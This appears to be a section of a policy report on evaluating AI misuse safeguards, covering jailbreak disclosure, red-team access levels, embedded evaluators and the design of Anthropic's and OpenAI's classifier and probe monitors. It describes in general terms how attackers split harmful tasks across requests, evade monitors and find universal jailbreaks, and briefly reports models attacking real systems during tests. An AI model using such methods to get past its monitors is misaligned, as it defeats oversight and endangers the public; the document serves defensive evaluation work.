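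Results from image classifiers suggest that the stronger test is necessary. Blacklight is a defence that rejects queries resembling previous ones, without needing to know which account sent them. An earlier attack had learned to evade it by observing its rejections. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) evaded it without observing rejections, using an attack that adjusted its own settings as it ran. They concluded that defences which respond to an attacker's behaviour are necessary but not sufficient.

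Testing is harder when no single request looks harmful. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a set of questions for measuring attacks that spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests. They wanted questions that a weak, unguarded model couldn't answer, since an attacker doesn't need a better model for questions a weak one can answer. They also required that a well-guarded model refuse each question and that several strong models agree on the answer when they didn't refuse. Of 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity passed all three filters.

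When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them, so it answered only 1.3 per cent correctly. When the attacker spread each task over several requests and used a weak model to combine the replies, 50.6 per cent of the answers were correct. Some of those were lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple choice, but a test that sent GPT-5 one harmful question at a time would still have missed nearly all of the problem. Brown and colleagues found promise in monitors that review a user's whole history. These monitors have to link the requests to one user, which an attacker may try to prevent by changing accounts.

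A test also has to measure the effect on innocent customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are similar enough to look like an attack. Even a low error rate can be a problem when attackers are rare. If one account in a million belongs to an attacker and the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary account in a thousand, it will flag about a thousand innocent customers for every attacker. The developer might respond to a flag with a closer review and save bans for stronger evidence.

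Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records of what customers do. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this has hurt its relations with customers. Keeping the design secret wouldn't reduce those customers' privacy, but it also wouldn't detect anyone attempting a jailbreak.

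### Publishing a finding without the attack

The developers who repair a weakness and the testers who check the repair need to see the working attack in full. Almost everyone else can learn from a general description. Davies and colleagues told both companies about their attack at least six weeks before publishing. They described the general approach and the results, but withheld the code, the text of the attacks on the companies' systems and some technical details. They published because they believed that no simple repair would stop the attack, that capable attackers were probably working on similar ideas, and that defenders needed to know the limits of checking one request at a time.

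They also tested whether withholding these details worked, by watching experienced engineers try to reproduce the attack from the public paper. The engineers had to do substantial research and development. According to UK AISI, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Withholding the details therefore delays a skilled attacker, but not for long, and AI agents that can design attacks may shorten the delay.

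The developer, at least, needs the details of a reported jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of one. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, so it worked from a report that it believed was the source of the concern. The company disputed that the jailbreak was serious, but later trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic, the new classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often.

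Some confidentiality agreements cover much more than the details of an attack. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Anthropic's bug bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants to disclose even repaired jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's equivalent agreement covers findings as well as prompts and the model's answers. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers immediately.

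Anthropic already runs a more open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme requires no confidentiality agreement and allows publication at an agreed time. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

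Secrecy can also make a jailbreak appear less serious. Anthropic's draft severity scale adds four scores, one of which measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on this measure. That score fairly describes the immediate risk, but someone else may discover the technique independently. The draft allows a higher final rating in some cases, such as when no quick fix exists.

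Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse to grade the reports, because developers have an interest in understating how serious the reported flaws are. The clearinghouse would also notify every affected company and publish figures on how many jailbreaks researchers had found in each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre, though developers don't have to respond to them.

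## Giving red teams inside access

A developer that hides a safeguard's details from the public can still show them to testers. Outside testers usually see much less than the developer's own staff, which limits the failures they can find.

### Kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to a model from information about it and from the time allowed for testing. They wrote about tests for dangerous abilities, but their scheme also covers safeguards. It has three levels, each including everything in the level below.

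| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries before release, an unguarded copy, the model's raw reasoning, classifiers on or off | Token probabilities, classifier responses, control over sampling, retraining on the tester's own data | Activations, gradients, direct access to the classifiers, retraining towards any goal the tester sets |
| Its safeguards | A list, their design and their measured performance | Nothing | Blocking thresholds, the data used to train them, rules on staff access |
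| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | Nothing | More than 20 working days |

AL1 counts as black-box access, but it already lets testers attack the system with its classifiers switched off, as a control experiment. Testers can also use the unguarded copy, which has had no training to refuse, to see how much the safeguards matter. If that copy can't answer a harmful question correctly, an attacker gains little by getting the question past a filter. Anthropic reports that unguarded copies helped government testers judge more precisely how harmful an answer was.

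At AL1, testers can't see how a classifier responds to each request, so a red team needs AL2 to get a usable signal from it. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2 without much risk.

Token probabilities, also part of AL2, save a lot of queries. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request in one reply out of 10,000. A tester who can only read the replies needs about 30,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. If the interface can score text that the tester supplies, the tester can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a compliant opening to estimate, from one query, how often the model would produce it. The estimate covers only that opening, so the tester has to think of the likely ones.

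Retraining shows whether refusal training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. If a short round of retraining brings the ability back, the model had it all along. This matters most where customers can retrain the model, as some developers allow.

Testing a probe requires access to the model's activations, because the probe takes them as input. Activations can also help red teams find failures that almost no ordinary query would trigger. Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it drops its safeguards whenever its input contains a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ such sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 30,000 years. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes methods that look for signs of such a trigger in the model's gradients.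 These methods can also miss the trigger, but they don't require guessing the sequence.

Testers need time to use this access. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, a team with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because it can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's attack that used only block decisions took months to develop, so even 20 working days would have been too short for it.

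The timing of tests also matters. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, but many outside tests have covered only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some risks, because a company's staff may use a model long before the public does. It gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

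### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that testers who see only inputs and outputs can't examine a system thoroughly. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the results depend on testers' guesses about which ones matter. Testers also can't study an input filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

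Casper and colleagues also distinguish white-box access from outside-the-box access, which means access to the code, documents, training data and internal test results. Neither can replace the other, because a tester needs a monitor's weights to run gradient-based attacks and its training records to learn which attacks the developer trained it on.

For a developer nervous about handing over its model, the most useful idea from Casper and colleagues is "de facto white-box" access. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and testers send in programs that run on the model and return results. Testers can then use every white-box method the paper lists except copying the weights. Developers therefore can't justify refusing gradient attacks or retraining by saying they would have to hand over the model.

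A tester with more access can run every test available to a tester with less, so it is hard to dispute that more access allows more scrutiny. It is much less certain how many more failures the added access reveals. Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open-weight models, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried it on a closed model.

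### Does access change the findings?

In attacks on published defences, knowing the design of the MELON defence made a search noticeably more successful, while gradients added little beyond what a search could learn from output scores. So the developer of a text monitor would probably help testers more by giving them scores and design documents than by giving them gradients.

The most detailed account for a deployed safeguard is Anthropic's report on its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The two organizations tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them classifier scores, design documents, models with different amounts of protection, and prototypes of safeguards it hadn't yet deployed. It also gave them its detailed content policy, including the specific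 requests that the classifiers should block. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

The institutes found several universal jailbreaks. One of them led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak would have left similar ones working. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helped the institutes find more sophisticated attacks, and that long collaboration revealed more complex weaknesses than single tests did. This is plausible, and the company had little reason to publicize its own failures. But no equally skilled team attacked the same classifiers with less access, so nobody knows how many of the jailbreaks the institutes would have found anyway.

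METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had inside access when it reviewed a different subject, Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated R&D. It saw a private version of the company's risk report and a lot of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The private data may have led METR to this view, though a sceptical reader of the public version could perhaps have reached it too. Outside testers with deep access also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026.

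A developer could measure how much access helps by planting the same 20 weaknesses in two copies of a monitor. It would give the copies to two equally skilled teams and show only one team the monitor's scores. If that team found 14 and the other found 8, access probably helped, although with so few weaknesses the difference could still be luck. The developer would need to repeat the experiment with other teams before paying much for the extra access.

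### Evaluators inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on its safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. The announcement said that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access".

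The team's six members have company equipment and a place to work. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their analysis. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

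METR had already begun working at Anthropic in August, on a report about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

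A committee of the House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Redactions don't always matter so much. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since a company's pace of research is a more valuable secret than most facts about its safeguards.

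OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) describes their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Most of this work concerns what models do of their own accord, but Apollo's work on detection and METR's work on monitors test safeguards.

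The published terms allow a fairly close comparison of three of these projects.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Contact with employees | About fifteen interviews | Approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Not covered in Transluce's summary of the terms |
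| What the company can ask to remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | None stated | Nothing learned only from employees, unless OpenAI confirms it | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may say about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

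The rule about employees could keep important findings from being published. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a month. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from records it is allowed to see. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

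The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cover at least one internal-only model, but the public will learn nothing about that model's results. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This helps outside readers see which tests the evaluators couldn't run as well as which ones they did.

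OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx says employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

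Developers may also want to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before they become public. A delay is reasonable for a working jailbreak. But if a weakness has no fix, waiting for one would let the developer block publication indefinitely, so the agreement should set a final publication date.

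### What the European code requires

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these terms with evaluators they had chosen. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets some common minimum terms for the developers that sign it. Signatories must give external evaluators appropriate access, information and time. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The code is vaguer about access than about time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which would make AL1 the minimum, but they admit that the code can be read differently.

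Charnock and colleagues base part of their case on the code's provision for models already on the market. It requires that external evaluators get access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to the models' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the costs and security risks are about equal. They also infer that evaluators should be told what the safeguards are, because it is hard to assess whether safeguards work as planned and whether people can get round them without knowing this. Both inferences are sensible, but a developer that wanted to give less access could argue that the code doesn't state them.

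A standard based on the state of the art should rise as developers grant more access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 working days. By November, METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, or about 55 working days, and OpenAI had promised Apollo four months. These projects examine a company's practices as well as particular models, so they aren't a perfect precedent for testing a single release, but they make it harder to argue that longer visits are impractical.

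### Costs and remedies

Theft of the weights is the most serious risk of deep access, because a thief could run the model without the developer's monitors. Even testers who never receive the weights can learn what the developer wants to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct some of its parameters. Testers could also leak the weaknesses they have found, or misuse a copy without safeguards, for example to help with a cyberattack.

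A structured interface, which runs the testers' programs on the developer's machines, removes much of the risk that someone will copy a large model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the interface sends out at most one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take more than five years. The same limit doesn't protect a linear probe that reads 8,000 activations, because its weights fit into 16 kilobytes. A developer that lets testers work directly on a small monitor should assume they could copy it, and rely on its choice of testers and on being able to train a replacement.

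Many of the other remedies come from ordinary auditing. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, records of every file opened, screened staff and confidentiality agreements. Technical tools such as secure enclaves, which protect data while a computer is processing it, would let the two sides work together without revealing secrets to each other. These tools are still too slow and awkward for routine use on large models.

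Testing in the developer's offices avoids some of these technical problems. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called it the preferred format but thought it wasn't feasible at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown that it can be done, at least for a few small teams.

On-site work may also be safer than testing elsewhere. OpenAI describes an exercise run by the security company Irregular, in which OpenAI's models were supposed to attack fictional targets in an environment without internet access. A configuration mistake had left the environment connected, and a model broke into a real website that had the same name as one of the targets. An evaluator that tests offensive abilities or removes safeguards needs an environment at least as secure as the developer's own. A developer's environment can also be misconfigured, so somebody should check for an internet connection before the test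 starts.

Someone at the company also has to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the visitors. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single contact person and standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate every project from the beginning. A long test may delay a release, or the model may change so much during it that the results no longer apply to the version customers get.

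Evaluators who work this closely with a developer can lose some of their independence. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Evaluators also depend on developers for access. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and decides on requests for further access, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

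An evaluator that works for several developers may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. METR has projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so this risk already exists. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and a cooling-off period. Stricter rules, however, leave fewer qualified people for the work, which requires knowing how these systems fail. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

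### Researchers without a contract

A researcher who has no agreement with a developer gets less than AL1 and can test only the commercial product, with its safeguards on and its request limits in place. If the answer to a dangerous question is poor, the researcher often can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a safeguard held it back. Researchers can instead study open-weight models, which everyone has full access to, but the results may not apply to a commercial system with private monitors.

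The researcher may also be breaking the developer's terms of service. Joining a bug bounty solves that problem, but sometimes requires accepting a strict confidentiality agreement.

A safe harbour is a promise by the developer not to punish researchers who probe its systems in good faith and follow certain rules. One form protects them from lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit may well stop a university researcher, but criminals seldom care about terms of service, so the developer should lose very little by offering this protection.

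Protecting researchers from account bans is harder, because bans are themselves a safeguard. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, an attacker who needed hundreds of thousands of queries would make the same claim. A developer could register researchers in advance and exempt their accounts, or it could ban them as usual and restore the accounts of those who reported what they had found. Restoring accounts afterwards seems safer for research on the deployed product, since the monitoring keeps working and the researcher learns when it reacts. But waiting for accounts to be restored would be too slow for a study that needs many thousands of queries, and such a study is better done under a contract.

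Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI has opened a public channel for reporting safety flaws in its models' behaviour, which software bug bounties tend to exclude. But a channel run by one company doesn't alert the others, whereas the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed would.

Evaluators have begun to agree on some rules of their own. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which Transluce reports to the developer before publishing, from behavioural flaws, which include most weaknesses in safeguards. Transluce wants to keep more freedom to publish behavioural flaws so that developers feel pressure to improve.

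Universal jailbreaks don't fit this division well. Transluce counts them as security vulnerabilities because they are so dangerous, but its definition also requires a specific, feasible fix. Some jailbreaks have no simple fix, but early warning still makes sense because the developer can at least watch for the attack.

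## Safeguards on models served by their developers

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests through an app or a web service. The developer can add monitors, replace them quickly, and ban users who repeatedly trigger them. Outsiders can assess the safeguards only through what the developer publishes and the testing it allows. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published tests of their hosted models' safeguards in enough detail to judge them by the five requirements.

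### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for content that would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many example requests and answers, which Anthropic varies by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results, along with harmless questions from a contractor that teach them what to let through. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can amend the list and generate new examples.

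The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from February 2025, used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. A prototype withstood 3,000 hours of attacks, but Anthropic said it might not be practical to deploy because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, of which 86 per cent succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. This version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

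Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight test questions. Four people did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, even though the earlier 3,000 hours of testing had found none.

The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Participants also had a fixed target, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The grader made some mistakes, such as refusing to grade about 1 per cent of submissions. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different result on a second run.

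### What changed in 2026

Further testing showed that the old design's answer classifier could miss an answer that was harmful only in the context of the request, because it wasn't given the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then checks the answer together with the request as the model writes. The new classifier was harder to get past but took 50 per cent more compute to run than the old pair.

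Anthropic cut the cost by adding a cheaper classifier in front. The cheap one reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, and only the expensive one can refuse. The cheap one can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying customers. Call the cost of running the expensive classifier on all traffic 1. The cheap one is about a third of the size and passes on about 10 per cent of traffic, so together they cost

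$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10\times 1 \approx 0.43.$$

Most of that computation comes from the first classifier, so Anthropic next replaced it with a linear probe, which adds very little work because it reads activations that Claude computes anyway. For a medium-sized open-weight model, Anthropic estimates that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes 8 billion. In the final system, the probe passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, which brings the total computation to roughly 0.055. This is about an eighth of the earlier 0.43 and matches the saving that Anthropic measured.

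Training a probe to judge an answer while the model is still writing it is awkward, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentence and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent on that opening, although there is nothing wrong with it. Anthropic's solution has two parts. It averages the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a block. It then weights the training error at each position $t$ by

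$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. If the averages at three positions are $-4$, $-4$ and $2$, the third position gets 99.5 per cent of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can call the opening harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the confident false alarm at the third position gets nearly the whole penalty.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two raw scores:

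$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If an attacker lowers the classifier's score to $-3$ but the probe's score stays at 5, the combined score is 1.4, so a system that blocks anything above zero would still block the attack. Anthropic found that the probe and a separate classifier disagreed more than two separate classifiers did, so the probe and a classifier are less likely to miss the same attack.

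That finding comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges with red-teamers, and recorded attacks are a weak test. Anthropic also used the same data to choose the best mixture of scores for each pair of classifiers and to compare the pairs, which overstates how well the mixtures perform. The effect is probably small for the winning pair, since weighting the two scores equally did almost as well. Anthropic then had human red-teamers test the final system.

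### What the red-teamers found

Participants in Anthropic's bounty tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many items on a marking scheme as an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic classed a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on at least six of the questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
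|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing power is very large, but the ranking by robustness is much less certain because the counts are so small. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 28 per million, a range that includes the observed rates of all four systems. There is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. If all four systems were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, the three newer ones would do this well or better only about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. Even this comparison is imperfect,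 because the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards over the course of testing.

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system revealed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on all eight questions. FAR.AI's leaderboard requires success on only three quarters of requests. The vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it would have counted as universal under that rule, although FAR.AI judges individual answers differently.

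According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack also beat Anthropic's biological classifiers, using only their block decisions. The bounty is therefore good evidence of how well the safeguards resist people who enter bounties, but weaker evidence of how well they resist better-equipped attackers.

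A successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two of the attacks on the old design, its score fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one attack and 49 per cent with the other. But the gap between those two results suggests that an attacker could find a method that reduces the score less.

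The final system would have refused one request in 2,000 on ordinary traffic in December 2025. Anthropic compares this with about one in 260 (0.38 per cent) reported for the first version. Most of the improvement came before the probes were added, and the two systems just before the final one refused even less. The probe by itself also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier did, which biologists may notice more than the average customer would.

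Anthropic gained a good deal from making the classifiers testable. Attacks on the old design led directly to the new one, and Anthropic has said that it restructured its safeguards because of a jailbreak that government testers found. By publishing the architecture, Anthropic also revealed to attackers that the probe judges about 94.5 per cent of exchanges alone and passes on the rest. Attackers can't do much with this unless they can also see the probe's scores or Claude's activations, and Anthropic keeps both private, along with the trained classifiers.

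### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to its November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Outsiders usually lack an unguarded copy of a model, and this arrangement might seem to give them one.

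Suppose an approved organisation sends the same 100 requests to Mythos and Fable, and Mythos answers 80 while Fable answers 5. The extra safeguards on Fable would account for the 75-point difference. But Mythos may still have safeguards, such as refusal training and user monitoring, so the comparison measures only those that Anthropic has loosened for Mythos and misses any that the two versions share. Only organisations that Anthropic has approved can make this comparison, so most outside researchers still have no baseline.

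OpenAI also offers its model GPT-6 Astra with either standard safeguards or, for approved defenders, a looser setting called Daybreak Blue. It has published its own comparison of the two. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4 per cent under the standard safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. The safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, therefore caused nearly all of the failures under the standard setting. On a wider set of advanced cyber requests, Astra completed only 3.5 per cent even with Daybreak Blue, so that setting can't serve as a baseline without safeguards.

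Both companies have good reasons to restrict these versions. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited Astra itself to businesses so that they had time to address vulnerabilities, and compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

### OpenAI's layers

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

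OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals are stricter for accounts it considers risky. A fast classifier then checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower monitor reasons about the content and blocks whatever falls in a forbidden category. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also reads the model's activations while the model writes. If these suggest that the answer will be harmful, the system pauses it until a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI can also restrict, suspend or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms.

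This is close to Anthropic's design, since both companies use a reading of the model's activations that takes little compute to decide when to run a check that takes more. OpenAI describes its slower monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight monitor that Panfilov and colleagues attacked with up to 80 per cent success. Attackers can practise on the open-weight monitor in private. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well those attacks would work on OpenAI's own monitor, but a tester with access to both could find out fairly quickly.

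OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For jailbreaks about high-risk biology, the figures are 97.3 and 5.8 per cent. OpenAI's attacker programs wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly, and a new model might do better simply because the prompts weren't aimed at it. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models were at a disadvantage. To guard against a related problem, overfitting, it drew half of the prompts from an attacker program that had played no part in Astra's training. It also ran attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation, and Astra did better than earlier models against those too.

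These figures are for Astra without its monitors. To test the whole system, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, tried variations on them, and searched for new ones. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on the company's benchmark. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. The searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users can't. One part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard graphics chip, counting only the model under attack.

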